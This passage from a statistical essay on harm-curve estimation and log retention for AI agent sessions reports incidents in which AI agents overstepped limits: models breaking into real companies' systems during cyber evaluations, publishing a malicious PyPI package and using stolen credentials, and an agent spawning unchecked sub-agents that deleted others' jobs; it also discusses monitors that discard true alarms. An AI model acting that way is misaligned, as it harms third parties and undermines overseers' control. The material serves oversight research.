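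Users who allow training are also self-selected. People who work on confidential code are probably less willing to give permission, and their code may be more valuable to an attacker. The permission covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after turning it on, so the set of long-lived logs changes whenever users change their settings. The larger problem is that Anthropic de-identifies these logs, which protects users by removing the link that follow-up depends on. If a company reports a theft on day 120, a copy of the right session may still exist in the training data, but the developer may be unable to identify it.

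The seven-year limit for classifier scores helps a little, because long after the logs are gone, the developer could still use the scores to count flagged sessions and see how dangerous they looked. But the scores don't show what the agent did, and Anthropic states the seven-year limit only for flagged sessions. If the developer kept a score for every session for as long as the harm study runs, it would have some information about the sessions whose logs are missing.

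### Logs that the developer never holds

Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. This excludes them from the developer's estimate, just as contracts that forbid logging do, so the harm curve describes only the other customers.

Anthropic grants zero retention organisation by organisation, so the logs omit whole companies, which are unlikely to be typical. Many of the customers who found retention difficult work in regulated industries such as banking and health care. Their agents may have access to more sensitive systems, though their staff may also check the agents' work more carefully. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 invented sessions come from such customers and cause 230 of the 690 harms. A faultless study of the other 80,000 sessions would find 460 harms, a rate of 0.575%,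 while the rate across all sessions is 0.69%. If the developer knows how many sessions are missing, it can put bounds on the overall rate, but these run from 0.46% if none of the missing sessions caused harm to 20.5% if all of them did.

The 30-day rule for covered models brought some of these customers into the records for the first time. An organisation with zero retention had to accept the rule to use Claude Fable 5, and its sessions then had the same follow-up as everyone else's for those 30 days. Many customers objected, so in September 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Any flags go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic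 employee has to read the content.

The public beta began in November. Pogorelec reports that the system turns a suspected threat into a *Safety Case*, a notice without prompts or responses, which the customer's team can then investigate. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the provider operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment.

Anthropic can't follow these sessions unless the customer cooperates, but a customer can study its own sessions if it keeps the logs long enough. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement promises them control over storage, access and keys but doesn't mention a retention period. If each customer deletes every session after a fixed period of its own choosing, censoring is non-informative within each customer's data, and an analyst could average the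 customers' curves. But a company that pays for its own storage has a reason to save only the sessions named in a Safety Case. That would recreate the 6.5% problem in the customer's records, where the developer couldn't see it.

The changes also make it hard to compare months. Eligible customers received zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. A bank's Fable 5 sessions might therefore have been stored on Anthropic's servers for 30 days in July, not logged in October, and stored by the bank itself in December. If the harm rate in Anthropic's records fell between July and October, the reason might be that the records no longer included these banks.

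OpenAI had announced a similar scheme in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with the 30-day rule Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, while the new system, *Private Safety Processing*, looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI gives the same reason as Anthropic and adds that an agent may drift away from what the user wants during a long task, for example by continuing after being told to stop. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the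 content, for instance to appeal a decision.

This again excludes sessions from the harm rate, and voluntary sharing doesn't correct the problem. A customer who disputes a false alarm has good reason to share the log, while one whose agent did real damage may prefer not to. If so, the logs that reach OpenAI would make flagged sessions look safer than they are. The alert counts are complete, but they only count suspicions and contain no information about what happened on day 120.

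The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the scheme doesn't change consumer ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. The company planned to publish a technical white paper in September 2026, but no public copy seems to have appeared by early December. Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tracing a delayed harm would be one such incident, because somebody has to open an old log and the people who want to know the harm rate don't hold the key.

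### When the flags fail silently

The discussion so far has assumed that every session has a correct record of whether a classifier flagged it. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a long period when this was not true. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the report at length, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on all 186 pages, gives the same main figures.

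From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, mostly in open-ended conversation. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so dangerous traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report. The records would not have marked a conversation about weapons any differently from a harmless one.

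The raw transcripts still existed, however. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people had sent during those months. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

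This review was possible only because retention had not depended on the flags. If Anthropic had deleted unflagged transcripts after 30 days, as it does for covered models, only the last of the eleven months would have been left in April 2026, because nothing was flagged while the classifier was off. If traffic was steady, that is about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges. When flags determine which transcripts are kept, a failure in flagging also causes the evidence of that failure to be deleted.

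Sonnet 5 selected the transcripts that people read, and The Next Web's account mentions no random sample of the rest. Without such a sample, nobody can say how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The scan also searched for dangerous text and did not check whether anyone later used the answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist elsewhere.

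An "unflagged" session may be one that a classifier examined without finding anything, or one that no classifier examined. If an analyst puts both in one group, the group's risk rises during a classifier outage, and the analyst cannot tell why from the data. A record of whether the classifier ran, and which version, would distinguish the two kinds of session.

The distinction also matters in normal operation. Mowshowitz quotes the report on how Anthropic monitors its own employees' use of Claude. One monitor covers a 25% sample of the traffic in which common coding agents might take an impactful action, and 0.2% of some other traffic that involves tools. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. Many sessions without a flag were therefore never examined, and in some the monitor found a problem but the second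 stage discarded the alarm.

Another discovery in 2026 depended on old logs. According to Mowshowitz, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents it broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past runs.

In a third case, an employee whose use of Claude was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks, and the agents deleted a large number of other people's jobs. These deletions led to the agents' discovery. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, says that the team could not establish exactly what the agent had intended because the execution logs were missing.

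## One retention period for every session

A developer can prevent flags from affecting which logs are kept by setting each log's deletion date before anyone can flag the session. When a session starts, the logging system writes a deletion date into the log, using the same retention period for every session, say 180 days. The deletion job uses only that date. Classifier scores, reviewers' notes and bug reports can be added to the log, but they don't change the date. If the developer changes the retention period, the new one applies only to sessions that start after the change.

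Deletion is then unrelated to risk, and the estimate becomes very simple. Let $\tau$ be the common period in days and $N$ the number of sessions. For any day $t$ up to $\tau$,

$$\hat F(t)=\frac{\text{number of sessions that caused harm by day } t}{N}$$

The developer follows every session until it causes harm or reaches day $\tau$, so the Kaplan-Meier formula reduces to the fraction of sessions that cause harm by day $\tau$, and the analyst needs no weights. In the invented example of 100,000 sessions, a 180-day period lets the developer trace all 690 harms and get the correct estimate of 0.69%, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 0.74%.

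The curve can't continue past day $\tau$, when all the remaining logs expire. The table gives the end of the curve for three periods, assuming the later harms spread evenly over days 31 to 180. A log-day is one log stored for one day.

| Common period (invented example) | Harms traced | Curve ends at | Share of the 180-day harms | Log-days stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 276 | 0.28% | 40% | 3 million |
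| 90 days | 442 | 0.44% | 64% | 9 million |
| 180 days | 690 | 0.69% | 100% | 18 million |

By comparison, deleting unflagged logs after 30 days and flagged ones after two years takes 6.5 million log-days of storage. The same storage could keep every log for 65 days, which would give a correct curve up to 0.37%. Developers who need flagged logs to investigate misuse would not accept deleting them that early, but they can keep some logs for longer and leave the extra time out of the estimate.

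Users can still delete their own sessions early, and in many places they have a legal right to. If they delete 1% of the invented logs on day 30, and those sessions carry average risk, the worst-case bounds for day 180 are about 0.69% and 1.69%. The design therefore works best where early deletion is rare, and the developer should record how often it happens.

### Incident holds and the common analysis date

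An *incident hold* is an order to keep certain logs past their normal deletion date because of an investigation, a report or a lawsuit. Developers can't avoid holds. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office the power to order a company under its supervision to retain all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the AI Act. The Office generally has five years from an infringement to use its powers, so such a hold could last a long time.

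Held logs are usually the alarming ones, so using them in the later part of the curve brings back the bias. Suppose the common period is 90 days and the developer holds the logs of 500 invented sessions that are still harm-free on day 90. If 20 of them cause harm by day 180, Kaplan-Meier applies that 4% to all the sessions whose logs have expired:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{442}{100{,}000}\right)\left(1-\frac{20}{500}\right)\approx 4.4\%$$

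The true share is 0.69%. The remedy is to keep the 500 logs for the investigators but end every session's follow-up at day 90 in the analysis. This *common analysis date* can be no later than the earliest scheduled deletion. The curve then stops at 0.44%, the correct share for day 90, and the 20 later harms are listed separately. They still show what can go wrong, and an engineer may learn more from them than from the curve.

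The analyst should decide in advance to count a harm only if someone traced it before the common date. Otherwise, an investigator may use a held log to discover on day 200 a harm that happened on day 60, which would be impossible for a session whose log expired on day 90. Investigators also notice more harms in held logs while the window is still open, and a common date doesn't correct this. The developer can at least plan to record how each harm came to light and calculate a second curve from the channels that were open to every session, such as customer complaints.

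### How long the period should be

The retention period has to cover both the time until the harm happens and the further time until somebody notices and reports it. If every harm in the invented example reaches the developer 30 days after it happens, and the logs expire on day 180, the developer can trace only the 607 of the 690 harms that happened by day 150. A complete curve to day 180 would need logs that last 210 days.

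A developer who has always deleted logs after 30 days has no record of how many harms surface later, so they have to base their first choice of retention period on evidence from elsewhere. In the code that Rahman and colleagues followed, half the edits came after day 40. OpenAI took 54 days to detect the intrusion into the Australian statistics portal described in Bouke's review. The developer can also keep every log from one month of sessions for a year to see how late the harms come, or follow a random sample for longer at lower cost.

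### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored evaluation transcripts and found damage that nobody had noticed for months. The evaluations tested Claude's hacking skills by asking it to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

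On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began its own search and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations affected. It had searched 141,006 runs. Anthropic counts these as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though Mowshowitz describes them as times when Claude had it.

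The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

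In August Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, when it noticed that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

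Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to the company about the case, dates the incident with the research model to June. Only the months are known, so each delay is a range. The table compares these ranges with three retention periods Anthropic might have applied to the transcripts. It omits the Mythos 5 incident, which happened sometime between April and July.

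| Month of incident | Age when found | 30-day period | 90-day period | 180-day period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 24–53 days | Log exists only if the run was on or after 24 June | Log exists | Log exists |
| April | 85–114 days | Log gone | Log exists only if the run was on or after 25 April | Log exists |
| January | 182–242 days | Log gone | Log gone | Log gone |

With 30-day deletion, Anthropic would have lost the January and April transcripts and quite possibly the June one. Apart from PyPI's automatic removal of the malicious package, the transcripts seem to have been the only sign that anything had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the attacks. In the earlier example of the upload page, deletion breaks the link between the harm and its session, but the company still knows on day 120 that someone has stolen its data.

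A 180-day period would have kept the transcripts of all three incidents found in July, but the delays between those incidents and their discovery don't show how long a period is adequate, because they depend on when Anthropic looked. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and it began the full search because of a disclosure by OpenAI. If OpenAI had published in October instead, the April incident might well have gone unnoticed for six months.

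### Why incidents divided by runs is not a failure rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Counting the six affected runs instead gives about 4 per 100,000, and dividing the four known incidents by 481 million transcripts gives about 8 per billion. Claude's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, but the results differ by a factor of up to about 5,000. This is mainly because Anthropic widened the search, and most of the added transcripts came from tasks in which a break-in was never likely.

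The news site BTW Media calls such a percentage false precision, because the runs differed in model, date, configuration and opportunity to do harm. Four of the six affected runs also repeated one evaluation against one company, so they are closer to one event than to four. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Casar complains that the company has not fully answered questions about the period, models and types of evaluation that the 141,006 runs cover. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can tell what population the fraction describes or whether the older runs in it are complete.

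Opportunity alone can change the rate greatly. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the PyPI case in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this figure is probably too high, because the automated tool running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, an average over 141,006 mixed runs is a poor guide to what a model does when it has an impossible task and an open connection.

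To estimate a rate, Anthropic would first have to choose the group, for example all runs of one model between two dates on evaluations with an open connection. It would then have to keep all the group's transcripts for the same length of time and search them in the same way. A uniform retention period ensures only that the transcripts are kept equally long.

### When a new model replaces the old one

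Equal retention periods do not guarantee equal follow-up, because newer sessions have been followed for less time. Suppose a developer keeps every log for the full 180 days and switches to a new model. On the day of the analysis, 50,000 sessions with the old model have completed 180 days, and 50,000 with the new model have all reached day 30. Among sessions with no harm by day 30, the old model causes harm in 0.5% by day 180, and the new model will cause harm in 2%.

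| Invented example, days 31–180 | Old model | New model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions harm-free on day 30 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Harms that will happen | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 (1.25%) |
| Harms seen by the day of the analysis | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate | | | 0.5% |

After day 30, the pooled curve uses only the old model's sessions to represent both models, so it shows 0.5% when the true figure is 1.25%. A developer relying on it would conclude that later harm was still at its old level, even though the model now in use is four times as dangerous.

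Separate curves for each version solve the problem, but the new model's curve ends on day 30, and the developer has to wait another 150 days for the rest. Scaling up the old model's later harm would avoid the wait, but it assumes that both models' harms follow the same timing, which is as much a guess here as it was for flagged and unflagged sessions.

Risk rises between some versions and falls between others. In the simulated PyPI scenario, the share of runs with a severely harmful action rose from 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8, and fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has reservations about the exact ordering of the models, but differences this large make it unsafe to assume that a new model resembles the last one. Waiting for a 180-day curve for each model is also awkward because new versions arrive quickly. Opus 4.6 was still in development in January,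 and by September Anthropic was comparing it with seven other models. By the time the curve for one model is complete, many customers will have moved to another.

Sessions from before and after a change to a safeguard also belong in separate groups, even if the model is the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran this classifier on the incident transcripts and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

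Weighting can make this kind of error worse. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Auto-MD-bench*, where they had AI agents build medical prediction models. One task used a US health survey that examined people between 2011 and 2016, with deaths recorded up to 2019. How long a person could be followed depended entirely on the survey cycle, just as it depends on the model version in the invented example. In two of three attempts, an agent called Autoresearch corrected for censoring with weights that ignored the cycle. For people in some cycles, much of its combined model then predicted survival of only 10% to 30%.

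The probable reason is visible in the latest cycle, 2015–2016. Its records end before any survivor reaches six years after the examination, so the only people whose six-year status is known are those who died. A model trained on known outcomes will predict that almost everyone in that cycle dies. Applied to agent sessions, the same method could make a new model look extremely dangerous on day 180, whereas the pooled curve makes it look as safe as the old one. Weighting cannot fix this because positivity fails for the new model after day 30. Both faulty submissions still beat the benchmark's simple reference model on the main score, so that score would not have revealed the problem.

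### Privacy and the reduced record

The case against long uniform retention is that it stores a lot of ordinary people's data to trace a few harms. In the invented example, moving from 30 to 180 days adds 14.25 million log-days for the unflagged sessions and lets the developer trace 114 more harms among them, or one for every 125,000 added log-days. If there are 100,000 sessions a month, a thief who breaks into the archive finds about 600,000 logs instead of 100,000. Agent logs can be especially sensitive, because an agent may read source code, private messages and passwords while working.

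The *storage limitation* rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The law allows longer storage for statistical purposes, with safeguards, but a developer would still have to explain why it needs the full text of 95,000 unremarkable sessions for half a year.

Courts can also extend storage beyond what the developer promised. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court in 2025 ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced this broad order. An order that covers every log does not bias a harm estimate, because it lengthens follow-up regardless of risk. But it is worse for users than a selective order, since most of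 them have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The developer can answer much of this objection by deleting the content early and keeping a *reduced record* of every session for the longer period. The record needs enough information to place the session in the right group and to match it to any later harm report.

| Field in the reduced record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random session number, with the key to the customer stored separately | Counts the session once and connects a customer's report to it |
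| Start and end of the session, and time of each consequential action | Sets time zero |
| Versions of the model, the agent software and the safeguards | Allows separate curves |
| Type of customer and task, number of actions, tools used | Allows grouping and weighting |
| Identifiers of code changes, messages and orders, and fingerprints of files | Links a later harm to the session |
| Outside network addresses contacted | Helps to find unexpected access |
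| Which classifiers ran, and their scores | Separates sessions without a flag from sessions that nobody examined |
| Approvals and reversions, with times | Shows which actions took effect |
| Planned and actual deletion dates, reason code, any hold | Documents the end of follow-up |
| Date and type of any harm, date of the report, how it came to light | Supplies the outcome |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but reconstructing a long file from its code is impractical. Changing a single character changes the code, so the identifier a version-control system gives each change is more reliable for software.

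In the upload-page example, the company finds the faulty change on day 120, and its identifier matches a reduced record. The developer can count the theft, attribute it to the right model version and place it on the harm curve. But without the session's content, it can't tell whether the agent overlooked the file-type check or the user asked it to leave the check out. If the developer needs the content to decide whether the agent caused a kind of harm, follow-up for that harm ends when the content is deleted. The developer should delete content at the same age for all sessions, or at least judge all harms from the reduced record alone. Otherwise it will confirm harms more often in the sessions whose content it has kept.

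The reduced record could only partly have replaced the full transcripts in Anthropic's search. A list of outside addresses would have preserved roughly what the first scan of the 481 million transcripts looked for. But that scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, nearly 2%, and Claude then had to read them to identify the break-ins. With reduced records alone, Anthropic could probably have learned little more in August than that a run in January had reached the internet.

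A reduced record is still personal data under the GDPR as long as someone can use a key to connect it to a person, so it needs its own deletion date. Destroying the key would solve the legal problem but would also break the link that follow-up depends on.

The log has to include the right fields from the start, because nobody can recover missing ones once the content is gone. According to a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial, engineers usually choose what to log with debugging and cost in mind, months or years before anyone asks what an agent did. For example, if the log records only that "the service" answered, an analyst can never tell whether the old model or the new one did.

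### Legal minimum and maximum periods

The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for the logs of high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring and credit scoring but usually not ordinary coding agents. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For certain biometric systems, the logs must also include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result.

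The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) (European Union, 2024) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties apply unless other law, in particular data protection law, requires something different. The GDPR can therefore override the six-month minimum, but it sets no maximum number of days. A developer who wants a longer period has to justify it by its purpose, and evidence about how late harms surface would be a good part of that justification.

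None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, and the current dates are:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product-safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

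A legal minimum retention period helps with estimation even though it doesn't require equal periods. If a provider keeps ordinary logs for exactly six months and flagged ones for years, an analyst can cut off follow-up for both at six months and get a sound curve up to that point. But six months would not have been enough for the oldest of Anthropic's incidents. Even if the run took place as late as 31 January, the company could have deleted its transcript on 31 July, before it found the incident in August.

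## Following a random subset of sessions for longer

Keeping every log for 180 days gives a correct harm curve, but most of the extra storage goes to unflagged sessions that never cause harm. A small random sample can supply much of the same information. The developer deletes most unflagged logs on day 30 as before, keeps a random few until day 180, and counts each one as representing many deleted logs. Statisticians call this *double sampling*, because a second sample fills in what the first round of data collection missed.

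### From postal surveys to survival curves

The method comes from postal surveys. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed it in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted 2004), mainly to reduce the bias that missing answers cause. The survey office mails a cheap questionnaire to the whole sample, then sends interviewers to a random part of those who did not reply (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, 2018). If the interviewers visit one in five, each interview counts five times and each postal reply counts once. NORC, a survey research organisation, gives the American Community Survey as a large example. The US Census Bureau wrote to households, telephoned those that didn't answer, and then pursued only a subsample of the rest.

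In 2001 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin adapted the method to survival curves. When patients drop out of a long study, researchers search for a random subset of the dropouts and find out who has died. According to Johns Hopkins' *Software for Estimating Survival Curve with Double-Sampling Data*, the design requires no assumption about how the survival of dropouts differs from that of other patients. Researchers cannot measure that difference from ordinary follow-up data. The design does assume that patients who entered the study at different times have similar survival. For AI sessions, the equivalent assumption fails when a developer replaces one model with another.

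Frangakis and Rubin also identified an easy mistake, which is to estimate one survival curve for dropouts and another for everyone else, and then average the two. A patient who enrolled six months before the study closed, and who would have dropped out after twelve months, counts as having stayed. Among those who stayed, patients with short follow-up are therefore a different mix from patients with long follow-up, so the censoring is informative within the group. The remedy is to average the two groups' hazards at each point in time, weighted by group size, and build a single curve from the result. A developer who analyses sessions before all of them have reached day 180 should take the same precaution.

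Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001) objected in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article* that the method used too little of the available data because it ignored the symptoms and laboratory results that American clinical studies usually record.

According to Levis and colleagues, double sampling requires two conditions among the cases with missing outcomes. Selection for the second sample must be unrelated to the outcome after adjusting for the recorded features, and every case must have a nonzero chance of selection, whatever its recorded features (positivity). Weighting for unplanned censoring requires similar conditions, but the analyst has to estimate the probabilities because no designer has set them, as one does in double sampling.

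### The procedure for session logs

Suppose the developer deletes unflagged logs after 30 days and flagged logs after two years, the rule that made the Kaplan-Meier estimate more than nine times too high. The developer can keep that rule and also follow a random sample of sessions for longer.

1. On day 29, before any deletion, the logging system draws a random number for each unflagged session and selects the session with a chance of 2%.
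2. The system writes this chance, the *inclusion probability*, into the reduced record of every session, whether or not the draw selected it. Flagged sessions have an inclusion probability of 1 because the developer keeps them anyway.
3. The developer keeps the selected logs until day 180. Nobody may release one early because it looks dull, or swap it for a more interesting one.
4. Reviewers look for harm on fixed dates, for example days 60, 90, 120 and 180. They search the same breach notices and vulnerability databases and put the same questions to the customer for every session, flagged or not.
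5. The analyst weights each session by one over its inclusion probability, so each selected unflagged session counts as 50.

The system could also make the draw when the session starts, but waiting until day 29 lets the inclusion probability depend on what the developer has learned by then. If the system stores the seed of its random number generator, an auditor can repeat the draw later. No AI developer seems to have published a retention rule that includes a random draw.

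Late reports will tempt the analyst to break the rules in two situations. If a user reports a selected session on day 60, it becomes a flagged session but must still count as 50, because the developer has already deleted about 49 others like it that nobody can now flag. If a customer reports a theft on day 120 and sends in its own copy of a log that the developer deleted on day 30, the analyst must leave this harm out of the estimate, because the selected sessions already represent it. If such reports revealed 20 of the later harms, adding them would raise the estimate from 690 to 710 on average.

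Survey offices have the same problem with late replies from people outside the subsample. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these replies out is correct but "extremely distasteful to many survey managers". The Census Bureau includes them, accepts some bias, and draws the subsample late so that such replies are rare.

### The weighted harm curve and its error

Let $\pi_i$ be the inclusion probability of session $i$, $T_i$ the day of its harm, and $s$ the set of sessions whose logs the developer keeps past day 30. For any later day $t$ up to 180, the estimated harm curve is

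$$\hat F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\left[D(30)+\sum_{i\in s,\ 30<T_i\le t}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\right]$$

where $D(30)$ is the number of harms by day 30, when the developer still had every log. If the system draws each session independently, the analyst can estimate the variance from the same harms:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big(\hat F(t)\big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\in s,\ 30<T_i\le t}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2}$$

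Flagged sessions add nothing to the variance, because their probability is 1.

Without sampling, the developer in the invented example traces 576 harms and misses the 114 later ones from unflagged sessions. A random 2% sample includes about 1,900 sessions, which contain 2.28 of the missed harms on average. Multiplying that average by 50 gives 114, and adding the 576 traced harms gives the correct total of 690.

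The estimate from a single draw is 576 if the sample contains no later harms, and it rises by 50 for each one the sample contains, so it can never be exactly 690. The standard error of the total is $\sqrt{114\times 0.98/0.02}$, or about 75 harms, which is 0.075 percentage points on a true rate of 0.69%.

| Share of unflagged logs extended (invented example) | Sessions | Log-days added | Later harms expected in the sample | Standard error of the total |
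|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 0.14 million | 1.1 | 106 |
| 2% | 1,900 | 0.29 million | 2.3 | 75 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 0.71 million | 5.7 | 47 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1.43 million | 11.4 | 32 |
| 100% | 95,000 | 14.25 million | 114 | 0 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many logs. These errors reflect only chance in which sessions are sampled. To estimate the underlying rate rather than the count in these particular 100,000 sessions, the developer also has to include the chance variation in the 690 itself. That raises the error of 75 to about 79, and the error of 32 to about 41.

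Even the 2% sample is usually enough to tell whether 40% or only 10% of the harms from unflagged sessions appear by day 30, which the flag-based rule left open. If only 10% do, unflagged sessions would lead to 684 harms after day 30, and the sample would contain about 14 of them, compared with two or three if 40% do.

The weights are essential. An analyst who pools the 1,900 selected sessions with the flagged ones and computes an unweighted Kaplan-Meier estimate gets 4.8%, still about seven times too high.

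### When the chance of selection depends on risk

The 2% draw gives every unflagged session the same chance of selection, although the developer often knows that some are riskier. Suppose the developer ranks the unflagged sessions by a risk score, such as a classifier's output below the threshold for a flag, and the riskiest tenth contains 80% of the sessions that later lead to harm. That tenth has 9,500 sessions, of which about 91 lead to harm, compared with about 23 of the other 85,500.

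The developer can extend follow-up for 8% of the high-scoring tenth of sessions (760) and 1.33% of the rest (1,140). The total is still 1,900 sessions, but the standard error falls from 75 to about 52. Each harm found in the high-scoring group counts as 12.5 harms in the estimate, and each one found in the other group counts as 75.

These percentages follow from a rule. When every session takes the same effort to follow, the estimate has the smallest error if the developer samples each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For rare harms, that standard deviation is roughly the square root of the risk. The high-scoring sessions are 36 times as likely to cause harm later, so the developer should sample them at six times the rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, although Rao (2018), in *An Estimation Method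 for Non-Ignorable Non-Response*, notes that Tchuprow had derived it in 1923.

Retention can therefore depend on risk, as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of longer follow-up and the analysis uses that chance. A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the harms were spread evenly over all unflagged sessions, the 8% and 1.33% design would still give 690 on average, with a standard error of 88.

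If the developer spent the whole budget on the risky tenth, it could never find out whether the score is as good as the example supposes, because nobody would be following any low-scoring sessions. Extending 1,900 of the 9,500 sessions in that tenth and none of the others would give an estimate of about 667 harms, with a standard error of only 19. If the score is that good, this estimate is closer to the truth than most estimates from the correct design. With a worthless score, following only the risky tenth would miss about 103 of the 114 harms, and the standard error would be even smaller.

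Medical researchers have used the same freedom. Qian, Frangakis and Yiannoutsos (2019), in *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR*, let the chance of tracing a patient depend on anything recorded up to dropout, as long as the analysis includes the same variables. They cite earlier work in which concentrating on patients with particular histories saved more than 35% of the resources. Favouring people who dropped out recently can also be practical, since they are easier to find.

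### HIV programmes that searched for lost patients

The best evidence that double sampling works in practice comes from HIV treatment in Africa, where many patients stop coming to the clinic and the clinic doesn't learn which of them have died. The table shows four programmes. Each estimate before tracing treats lost patients as censored.

| Programme | Patients lost | Sought | Outcome learned | Mortality before tracing | Mortality after weighting |
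|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2 years | 28,111 | 2,892 | 2,163 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Western Kenya, 1 year | 3,624 | 1,143 | 621 | 1.7% | 9.2–9.9% |
| Malawi, 1 year | 583 | 305 | 202 | 9% (women), 16% (men) | 15% (women), 23% (men) |
| Uganda, 3 years | 806 | 406 | 176 | 7.4% | 18.5% |

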